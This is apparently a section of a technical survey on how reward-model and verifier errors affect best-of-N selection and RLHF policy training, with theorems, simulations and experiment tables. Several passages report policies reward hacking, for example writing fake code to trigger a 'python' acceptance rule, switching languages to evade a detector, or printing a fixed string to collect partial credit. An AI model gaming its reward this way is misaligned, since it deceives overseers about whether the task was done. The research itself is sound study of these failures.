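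The fourth theorem is the optimistic one. If error and true reward are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, then the expected true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty loosens. The exact solution of the penalized problem shows why. It multiplies each response's probability by

exp(r̂/β) = exp(r*/β) · exp(e/β).

If the error e is independent of the true reward, the factor exp(e/β) has the same average at every level of true reward and cancels when the probabilities are normalized. The policy then has the same distribution of true reward as a policy trained with the same β on an exact reward model, and the error only adds KL divergence. This argument requires the average of exp(e/β) to be finite, but a heavy-tailed error makes it infinite at every β.

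The last two theorems replace the KL penalty with a cutoff that keeps only responses scoring above t. As t rises, the average true reward of those responses returns to its starting value if the error is independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential.

Gui and colleagues fill in the case between these two for best-of-N with a bounded true reward. Suppose 30% of answers are right, and the score is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus an independent error. To score 100, a wrong answer needs an error of 100 and a right one needs only 99. What matters is how much more likely the smaller error is:

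- With normal errors, the advantage of right answers grows without limit as scores rise, and best-of-N approaches 100% correct.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, the advantage is constant. If the scale is 1, it is a factor of 2.7, and best-of-N levels off at 54%.
- With power-law errors, 99 and 100 are almost equally likely, so a very high score says nothing about correctness. Best-of-N rises at first and then returns to 30%.

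The tail of the error distribution determines the true reward that best-of-N eventually reaches, but reaching it may take an impractical number of samples. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from Student's t distribution, whose power-law tails get thinner as the parameter ν increases. With ν of 6 or less, true reward began to fall before N = 512 at every correlation they tried. With ν = 30, it was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A developer who never draws more than a few hundred samples can ignore a tail that thin.

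Heavy tails inflate the scores of best-of-N less than those of a KL-constrained policy, because best-of-N can't make any response more than N times as common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds the growth of the average score by a multiple of (log N)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail and θ = 2 covers normal scores. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples quadruples this bound at θ = 1/2 and multiplies it by 1.4 for normal scores. The true reward can still return to its starting level even when the score is bounded.

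### Errors that depend on quality

Light tails are not enough without independence, which is a strong assumption. Suppose the reward model's errors are normal with mean zero, and so have light tails. Half of all responses are decent, with a true reward of 1 and an error standard deviation of 1. The other half are bad, with a true reward of 0 and an error standard deviation of 2.

| Score above | Decent responses | Bad responses |
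|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 31% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| 6 | 0.00003% | 0.13% |

Bad responses outnumber decent ones above a score of 2, and by more than 4,000 to 1 above a score of 6. Best-of-N with a large N therefore does worse than picking at random, even though the reward model's scores are correct on average for every kind of response.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) similarly describes selection on checkable tasks as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The outcome depends less on the average scores of right and wrong answers than on how widely each group's scores spread.

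Gui and colleagues prove the general result for normally distributed errors. As N grows, the true reward of the response that best-of-N selects approaches the level of true reward at which the error has the widest spread. If the reward model is least reliable on the worst responses, that level is below average. In their simulations of this case, true reward had started to fall by N = 512 in four of the six settings, and the largest drop took it below the average from random selection. One of the failing reward models had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

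Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward is standard normal and the reward model is exact except on mediocre responses, those with a true reward between −1 and 1. On those, it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses, so average true reward approaches a limit as scores rise. The paper gives this limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the best mediocre responses need the least noise to reach a high score. Either limit rules out the unlimited growth in true reward found in the fourth and sixth theorems, even though the errors average zero at every level of true reward.

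### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of scores from two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model, Starling's scores were approximately normally distributed. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the OpenAssistant model's scores were also close to normally distributed, while Starling's were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution has.

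Random sampling seldom reaches extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model's log-probability for it was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02 points but add 13 nats of KL divergence, so the KL penalty would easily prevent an exploit like this.

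Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined 5,000 Skywork-Reward-V2 scores for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem, and found that the upper tail was close to that of a normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues report that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts.

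All these measurements describe scores, but the theorems are mostly about errors. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Tails are also difficult to estimate, and *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes a protocol for catching false positives. Papers also define "heavy" differently. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) scale scores between 0 and 1 and call the tail heavy when many responses score near 1. Their method estimates this separately for each prompt and selects responses more cautiously when the tail is heavy.

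Since ordinary reward models looked light-tailed, Zhang and colleagues deliberately made one heavy-tailed. They raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, kept its sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the altered scores. With a KL penalty, the policy's score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With a Rényi penalty, which weights large probability ratios more heavily, it rose and levelled off. At order 2, this penalty is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. Raising the scores to these powers preserves every ranking, so the altered reward model has the same accuracy as the original and makes the same best-of-N choices, and neither test could have predicted the collapse.

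Their second experiment is closer to a natural failure. They trained a policy to find token sequences, readable or not, that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model overrates. Under the KL penalty, the upper tail of the Skywork model's scores became heavier than normal, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. A reward model's scores can thus look light-tailed on ordinary text and still be extreme on text that an optimizer finds. However, the setup made exploitation unusually easy because the reward model was not given the prompt.

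Gui and colleagues looked for harm directly in public sets of 32 responses per prompt, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, failures in the top ranks were rare and occurred only in code generation. Checking the top four responses predicted where limiting N would help, but no better than ranking accuracy did. 32 responses per prompt are too few to show much about errors rarer than about one in 32.

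In a separate test with 256 answers per problem, none of four reward models showed a clear decline in its share of correct selections when it saw both question and answer. One model's share did decline when the model saw only the answers to a set of mathematics problems, peaking at N = 4 and falling 6 percentage points by N = 256. The decline almost disappeared when a masked question was put in the usual place, so the unfamiliar input format probably caused it, rather than the missing information.

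### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured the overall effect of such errors in 2022, before most of this theory existed. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold reward follows

best-of-N: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d).

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

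Larger reward models had a lower β, so their curves bent down later. More data helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization but overoptimized at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty only made training stop sooner on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

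They linked each constant to a different kind of error. Independent noise makes the true reward rise more slowly than the score, which lowers α. It can't explain a decline in true reward, because under the normal-error formula true reward always rises with the score. They attributed β mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length and keeps favouring it when answers are already too long.

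Kwa and colleagues were puzzled that Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization, because reward models appear to have light tails, and light-tailed errors that are independent of true reward shouldn't cause it. They prefer the explanation that errors depend on true reward, because the features that earn undeserved points also make responses worse. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones. The length example and the simulations with uneven error spread both favour the first explanation, but nobody has measured this dependence in the OpenAI models.

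*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) later listed three alternatives to a curve that rises and then falls: a steady rise, an immediate decline, and a fall followed by a rise. Of these four shapes, model A produces the rise and fall, B the steady rise, and C the immediate decline. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-N curve never has more turning points than Q(u), the average true reward at each score percentile. Whether the curve has a single peak therefore depends on the reward model. Wen and colleagues likewise found both flat and falling curves among reward models of similar accuracy.

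Aouad and colleagues revised the role of data. Gao and colleagues had no formula for it, while Aouad and colleagues derive one by treating true rewards as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of n normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log n). If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit by only 37%. The theory also implies that the KL budget should grow with log M, since a larger budget gains nothing more.

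In their experiments with noiseless labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log M fitted almost equally well. The formula describes the height of the peak but not how steeply true reward falls afterwards. In the construction that shows the limit is nearly attainable, the score equals the expected true reward given the comparisons, so true reward levels off with extra optimization. True reward falls only if the scores are too high on average for the responses that optimization selects.

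## Is a consistent bias worse than random noise?

A consistent bias is usually worse than random noise under policy gradient training, even when its squared error is much smaller. Training combines scores from many responses to many prompts, so unrelated errors largely cancel. An error tied to a shared feature, such as length, pushes the policy the same way every time. Best-of-N picks one response to each prompt, so it doesn't average errors this way.

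### What an error does to the gradient

For a single prompt, policy gradient training moves the parameters along E_π[r̂ · ∇log π]. The vector ∇log π(y) has one entry per parameter and points in the direction that makes response y more probable. Training on the true reward would use r* in place of r̂, so the two gradients differ by

E_π[r̂ · ∇log π] − E_π[r* · ∇log π] = E_π[e · ∇log π].

The probabilities of all responses add up to one whatever the parameters are, so ∇log π averages zero under π. When one factor has a mean of zero, the average of a product is a covariance:

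gradient error = Cov_π(e, ∇log π).

Even a large error therefore leaves the expected update unchanged unless it correlates, over the responses the policy currently writes, with some direction in which the parameters can move the policy.

Suppose a policy has only one adjustable parameter, which makes its responses longer or shorter. Then ∇log π(y) is the length of y minus the average length, and the gradient error is the covariance between e and length. The update would still be right even if the reward model misjudged facts badly, as long as those mistakes did not favour long or short responses. A real language model has billions of parameters and can change in many more ways, but most parameter changes affect its responses to many prompts at once.

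Sutton, McAllester, Singh and Mansour used the same fact in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (1999) to show when a learned critic can replace the true values of actions without changing the gradient. One sufficient condition is that the critic is a linear function of ∇log π and has the smallest possible squared error under the current policy. Such a critic can be wrong about every action and still give the correct gradient, because least-squares fitting leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the critic's inputs, which here are the directions in which the policy can move. Reward models have no such guarantee, because developers fit them once, on responses that the current policy didn't produce. An error that is uncorrelated with ∇log π at the start of training can become correlated with it as the policy changes.

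### A large noise and a small bias

One reward model might add a separate random error, with a standard deviation of 0.3, to each response's score. Another might be exact except that it adds 0.05 points for each standard deviation by which a response is longer than average. If training samples n responses, each to a different prompt, the noise has a chance covariance with standardized length of about 0.3/√n, while the bias has a covariance of about 0.05 for any n. The two are equal at 36 responses, and at 10,000 the noise contributes only about 0.003.

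The bias's effect on the policy also accumulates over training. In the word-count example, responses average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50. Once a policy has drifted to 500 words, six standard deviations above that average, the second reward model overrates its responses by 0.3 points on average. By the regret inequality, a policy that maximizes this score can be up to 0.3 points worse than a good policy that still writes 200 words.

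The order reverses for best-of-N. The table assumes that true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 and are unrelated to length.

| | Noise of 0.3 | Length bias of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 95% |
| Best-of-N's true gain, relative to an exact reward model | 71% | 99% |
| Average error once length has moved six deviations | about 0 | 0.3 |

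Best-of-N selects on both kinds of error within each prompt, so the larger error does more harm. It also can't drift far in length. If lengths are normally distributed, a response six standard deviations above average turns up about once in a billion draws. A policy trained with a KL penalty can reach that length at a KL divergence of 18 nats, if β is as low as 0.008. So accuracy and squared error are good guides to choosing a reward model for best-of-N in this example, but they favour the wrong one for long training runs.

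### One weak verifier, used in two ways

Recent experiments on reasoning let researchers test this, because a program called a verifier can check the answers and researchers can add errors to its verdicts. The reward is usually 1 for an answer the verifier accepts and 0 for one it rejects.

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) used the same faulty verifiers for training and for best-of-32, with a one-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K math problems. The table shows how much of the gain from an exact verifier remained with the faulty ones.

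| Verifier | Best-of-32 | Training, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of verdicts reversed at random | 57% | 91% and 106% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed at random | 14% | 61% and 83% |
| Checks only the answer's format | about 1% | 30% and 16% |

Random reversals did much less harm in training than in best-of-N. If only one of 32 answers is right, reversing 10% of verdicts causes about three wrong answers to be accepted, and best-of-N can't distinguish them from the right one. The format check, a consistent error, was the most harmful of the three errors in both training and best-of-N. After training with it, 97% of the model's answers had the right format, but few more were correct than before.

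These experiments are small, with 80 training steps, and the 30% training figures come from an earlier step and a different set of questions. The percentages also don't show that the two methods had different accuracy ceilings. An exact verifier raised accuracy to 77% with best-of-32 and to 44% with training.

### How much random noise can training tolerate?

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of verifier errors and give a formula for random ones. If a verifier accepts a share f₊ of wrong answers and rejects a share f₋ of right ones, regardless of anything else about them, then

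expected reward = f₊ + J · r*, where J = 1 − f₊ − f₋.

Random errors multiply the expected gradient by J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The constant term f₊ shifts every reward equally, so it doesn't change the expected gradient. Reversing 40% of verdicts at random gives J = 0.2, so the policy learns more slowly but still in the right direction. At 50%, J is zero and the reward contains no information. Above 50%, J is negative and training moves the policy in the wrong direction.

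Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems and reversed the rewards for every response to a random share of the problems. With 40% of problems reversed, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under exact rewards. At 50%, training collapsed. But J doesn't fully determine the outcome. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with only 30% reversed.

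*Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested the formula on code generation, with five runs per setting and no KL penalty. According to Gupta and Joshi, the trained model solved 20.8% of problems with an exact verifier. At J = 0.3, it solved 16.0% when the verifier mostly erred by rejecting correct answers and 14.6% when it mostly erred by accepting wrong ones. Random noise can therefore worsen the result of a fixed-length training run, and the kind of error matters even when J is the same.

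How the noise is grouped matters too. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on 374 programming problems with three tests each and reversed 10% of test results in four patterns. The table gives the final reward on other problems, measured with exact tests.

| What the noise reverses together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (exact tests) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
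| All results for all responses to a prompt | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for all responses to a prompt | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test for one response | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Lv and colleagues had expected errors on single responses to have little effect on final performance, but here they did the most damage. GRPO's normalization probably explains this. If all eight responses to a prompt are right, their rewards are equal and GRPO learns nothing from them, which remains true if all eight rewards are reversed. Reversing only one gives that response an advantage of −2.6, which pushes the policy strongly away from a right answer. Most rows are based on only one or two runs, so the ordering is tentative.

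A model can improve even when J is zero. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The Qwen model may have seen the benchmark, since it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. This possibility also weakens the evidence from Lv and colleagues, who used a related model and the same benchmark. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

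### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained two models on arithmetic problems for 500 steps, never repeating a problem. Exact rewards raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

| Verifier error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random acceptance of wrong answers or rejection of right ones, at 20% or 50% | slower, usually with a similar final result |
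| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects every answer in English | much slower |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | collapses |

The damage from a systematic error depended on whether the verifier rejected right answers or accepted wrong ones. Rejecting right answers mostly slowed training, because the models learned to avoid the rejections. When the verifier rejected English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model confused the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Accepting wrong answers was worse, because a policy can then earn full reward without solving the problem.

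The two trigger words had such different effects because of what the models wrote along with them. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning, while one rewarded for "python" wrote imitation code and an arbitrary number as its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for exact rewards.

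Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the responses that contain a trigger. Multiplying it by the trigger's frequency gives the covariance between the true advantage and the presence of the trigger. If that covariance is negative, the reward error and the true reward push the policy in opposite directions. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a stall when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared before the policy learned to exploit them.

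The clearest comparison of bias with error rate used the verifier that accepts close answers. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, so that they were all too high or all too low. This one-sided verifier makes fewer mistakes than the two-sided one on the initial policy's answers, but training on it ended worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because errors on one side keep pushing the estimates in the same direction.

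### When a policy can learn the noise

A reward model's errors average out across prompts only while the policy can't learn each one separately. Because these errors stay fixed, many passes over a few prompts can teach the policy which response to each prompt is most overrated. If each prompt has eight equally good responses and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the policy can learn to give the response that best-of-8 sampling would pick, which is overrated by 0.43 points on average.

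Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object to robustness claims based on noise that changes at random, because an incorrect answer key stays incorrect. They took a published dataset of supposedly wrong labels, found that at least 16% were right, and removed those. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three passes over 12,769 problems whose labels were the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 9.0 points lower than with correct labels. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on correct ones because it already tended to give those answers.

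Because of that last detail, the wrong labels all push the model toward its existing habits, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this shared direction from the effect of memorizing repeated noise. A second experiment used 600 examples of turning questions into database queries, 372 of which contained human mistakes that needed correction. After ten passes, models trained on the uncorrected examples scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower than those trained on the corrected ones.

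Two other papers support the idea that policies learn the errors later. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a wrong label is reinforced only if the policy sometimes gives that answer. Early in training, accuracy rose about equally on problems with right and wrong labels, but it later fell behind on the mislabelled ones. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used about 2,000 problems and found that most models did nearly as well with up to 30% wrong labels as with none. But on one dataset, a Llama model earned almost the same training reward however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorizing the labels.

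### Length and style in learned reward models

Verifier experiments use artificial errors and rewards of 0 or 1. The best evidence on length bias in learned reward models comes from *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report on training Nvidia's reasoning models. The researchers built reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters from the same family of language models, then used the same recipe to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with each one. The smallest reward model scored 92.0 on RewardBench, an accuracy benchmark, and the largest scored 95.2.

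This gap of about three points came with a clear difference in behaviour. The policy trained with the 7B reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer responses, while response length stayed much more stable with the 72B model. The policy trained with the 7B model also did much worse on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, once the evaluation adjusted for style. The one trained with the 72B model scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition, and the choice of reward model made almost no difference to coding.

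The attempts to stabilize training with the 7B reward model show how a style bias can grow. Every run had a KL penalty, and the table shows the best checkpoint before collapse.

| Training method | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, adjusted for style | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 3.6 |
| Loss averaged over responses | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 2.1 |
| Loss averaged over responses, bounded rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 5.0 |

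Bounding the rewards let training run 400 steps longer and raised the ordinary score by about 2 points, but the adjusted score fell by 0.8. Limiting extreme scores can prevent a collapse without removing a steady preference for style. Wang and colleagues say smaller reward models are also noisier, so the comparison across sizes doesn't isolate length bias.

Style bias also appears in models that grade reasoning. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 43% of a policy's gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased its responses. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps but never exploited the other two.

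People can also test for a suspected length bias by grading a trained policy's responses and checking whether the gap between the reward model's scores and their own grades changes with length. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the human grades are accurate, about 150 responses are enough to detect a bias of 0.05 per standard deviation of length, even though that bias makes up less than 3% of the squared error. The test works only for features that someone thinks to check.

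### Do ensembles remove a shared bias?

Averaging several reward models reduces the errors that differ between them and leaves the shared ones. Suppose ten reward models each have independent noise of 0.3 and the same length bias of 0.05. Their average has noise of 0.095 and a squared error 88% lower than a single model's, but it still overrates 500-word responses by 0.3 points. The ensemble would therefore help best-of-N considerably, but in policy gradient training it mostly removes errors that would have averaged out anyway. Using the lowest of the ten scores, a common form of pessimism, doesn't remove the bias either, because all ten scores contain it.

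Eisenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from experiments in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it, because their members made similar errors. Ensembles did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when their members differed only in fine-tuning.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures how much language models' errors overlap when they act as judges. If k judges' errors have an average correlation c, the panel is worth about

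k / (1 + (k − 1) · c)

independent judges. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, that comes to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The shared mistakes also had a direction, since about half of them consisted of seeing a contradiction where there was none.

These judges evaluated fixed texts, and reward models' errors could overlap more or less than theirs. Methods that estimate and correct for shared errors have had mixed results. Gupta and Joshi report that one such method beat majority voting on most benchmarks. In another study, however, better ways of combining the votes made up no more than 11% of the shortfall relative to a panel whose members err independently. Neither study trained a policy on the combined scores.

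## Can a reward error be harmless, or even help?

Under policy gradient training, some reward errors do no noticeable harm, and a few make the policy improve faster than the true reward would. Whether an error is harmful, harmless or helpful depends on what the policy writes when training starts and on how long training lasts. Shang and colleagues identify the harmless and helpful errors by following a policy through training, whereas the regret inequality applies only to the final policy.

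### Where the probability goes

They study a softmax policy, which has an adjustable number f(y), the logit, for every response y:

π(y) = exp(f(y)) / Σ exp(f(z)), summed over all responses z.

Suppose that training can change each logit separately. In the limit of very small steps, the logit of y then changes at the rate

df(y)/dt = π(y) · A(y),

where the advantage A(y) is the score r̂(y) minus the policy's current average score. The factor π(y) is there because the gradient is an average over the policy's own responses. A high score therefore helps a response only in proportion to how often the policy already writes it.

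In their main illustration, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1. The policy initially writes the mediocre response half the time and the best one 5%, 10% or 15% of the time. The table shows the first step for the 5% case, once with the true reward and once with a reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1.

| Response | Starting probability | Change in logit, true reward | Change in logit, mediocre response scored −1 |
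|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad response | 15% | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the true reward, the best response has the largest advantage, but its logit rises only an eighth as fast as the mediocre one's. Since probabilities add up to one, the best response becomes less likely at first. With the wrong score, only the best response's logit rises.

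### Errors that change little

An error is usually harmless if the response still scores below the policy's initial average. With exact gradients the average score never falls, so the response's advantage starts negative and stays negative. In the table, the initial average is 0 under the true reward, so a reward model could give one of the bad responses −0.3 instead of −1 and training would still make that response rarer.

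The exception is an error on the best response. Model C from the three-response example scores the best response at 0.48, just below the initial average of 0.52, so training suppresses the response the policy should learn.

Errors on improbable responses also have little effect for a while. Suppose the reward model differs from the true reward only on a set Z of responses, by at most Δ. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy trained on the reward model stays within a distance ε of one trained on the true reward, up to time T, if

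π_ref(Z) ≤ 2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T)).

The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same set of responses. B is 1 when every response has its own logit. In the proof, the factor π(y) keeps a rare response's influence on the gradient small and also limits how fast its probability can grow. The probability of Z grows by at most a factor of exp(4B²T).

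This holds even with exact gradients, to which every response contributes. In real training, the policy may never write the rare response. Shang and colleagues' RLHF runs each drew about 80,000 responses, so a kind of response that the policy writes once in a million times had about an 8% chance of appearing in each run.

The guarantee is weak in two ways. First, the permitted probability shrinks exponentially with time T. For an error of one point and a distance of 0.1, it is about 9 × 10⁻⁶ at T = 1 and 7 × 10⁻⁴⁵ at T = 10. Second, Z must contain every response that the reward model scores incorrectly. Any particular long text is extremely improbable, but a length bias changes the scores of nearly all texts, so Z has a probability close to 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

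### Why underrating a mediocre response can help

The table already suggests how an error can help. Under the true reward, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre response. Once it has done so, it improves very slowly. If only the best and the mediocre response are left, p is the probability of the best one, and Δ is now the gap between their rewards, the logit equation gives

dp/dt = 2Δ · p² · (1 − p)².

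With a score gap of 0.2, raising the best response's probability from 1% to 2% takes about 130 units of time, and raising it from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 1,250. Both factors in the best response's update are small, because the policy seldom writes that response and the average score is already close to its score.

In Shang and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained on the true reward stalled near the mediocre response, and stalled longer when the best response started out rarer. The policy trained on the wrong score went directly to the best response. In an approximate solution of the equations for the 5% case, the best response falls below 0.1% under the true reward and needs tens of thousands of time units to recover. With the mediocre response scored −1, the best response passes 50% after about ten time units.

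The theorem behind the experiment compares how long the two policies take to come within a fixed distance of the best possible reward. If p₀ is the starting probability of the best response, the time with the true reward is at least proportional to p₀^(−14/13), while the time with the wrong score is at most proportional to p₀^(−1). As p₀ goes to zero, the gap between the two times grows without limit.

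These exponents are close together, so the constants matter. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 and a target within 0.1 of the best, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound only when p₀ is below about 10⁻⁷⁸. The theorem also assumes that p₀ is below about one in a million and that bad responses make up at most 8% of the total. In the experiment, they made up 35% to 45%. The theorem proves that the delay can be arbitrarily long, and the experiment shows that a delay also occurs under much milder conditions, but neither gives an estimate of the delay for a language model.

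Researchers knew about the stall before anyone connected it with reward errors. In a simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a policy with a bad starting point spent about 8 million iterations near an inferior option. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls the effect a "gravity well" and shows that it cannot occur if the best option gains the most probability in every update, a condition that softmax policy gradient can violate. Shang and colleagues add a proof that a policy can fall into the well even if it starts outside it.

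Changing the algorithm is another way to deal with the stall. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) weight each gradient term by a factor that depends on the response's advantage and on how surprising the response is. They prove that, in simple choice problems, the time needed to leave a bad option then grows only logarithmically with the initial probability ratio. Underrating mediocre responses therefore helps ordinary policy gradient, but a better algorithm might not need it.

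The error is also risky. It saves time but doesn't lead to a better final policy, because the true reward and the wrong score have the same best response. If the policy never writes that response during training, the true reward would still teach it the mediocre one, worth 0.8, while the wrong score rates the mediocre response no higher than the bad ones. Introducing such an error on purpose also requires already knowing which responses are mediocre.

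### Middling scores for bad responses

The same equations show a harmful error that is easy to overlook, in which a bad response gets a middling score, above the policy's initial average but below the score of the best response. The reward model still ranks the best response first, so a fully optimized policy would be perfect. But if the bad response is common at the start, the policy can stall on it for as long as it would on a truly mediocre one, with a much lower true reward. In the regret inequality, this error has no weight when training reaches the optimum and appears only in η, the term for unfinished optimization.

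*Agnostics* (2025), a paper on teaching language models to program in less common languages, describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Lua problems. A program that passed all the tests earned 1 point, and one that ran without crashing but gave a wrong output earned 0.2. The model learned to collect the 0.2. It often announced a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". It ended up scoring lower on Lua problems than a sibling model trained on Fortran.

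### Responses that move together

So far each response has had its own logit, but a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses. Shang and colleagues represent this by giving each response a list of features φ(y) and making the logit a weighted sum of them. The full equation is then

df(y)/dt = π(y) · A(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩, summed over the other responses z.

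The product ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ is positive when responses z and y have similar features, so training that makes z more common also raises the logit of y.

If the best and the mediocre response have opposing features, every update that makes the mediocre one more likely makes the best one less likely. This lengthens the stall, and from some starting points the policy never reaches the best response, even though its parameters could represent it. If their features are similar, learning the mediocre response can help the policy learn the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that in a range of such cases the true reward causes no long stall. When the similarity is high enough, the error of giving the mediocre response a low score, which helped with separate logits, prevents the policy from ever learning the best one. A program with one bug and its corrected version are probably similar in this sense,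 while a polite refusal and a full answer may not be.

The most serious obstacle to using the theory is that whether an error helps or harms can depend on similarities inside the network that nobody measures. The analysis also assumes a single prompt, logits that are linear in fixed features, and exact gradients. Shang and colleagues repeated the five-response experiment with sampled gradients and saw the same stall, but the theorems don't cover training on many prompts at once.

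### Should a partly correct answer earn partial credit?

Partial credit is a reward error that developers introduce deliberately. If only fully correct answers are useful, the true reward is 1 for those and 0 for all others, so giving half a point to a half-right answer overrates it.

Shang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on ordinary prompts, each with two added instructions from IFBench, a benchmark of constraints that a program can check. They compared a reward that gave 0.5 points for each instruction the response followed with one that gave 1 point only for following both.

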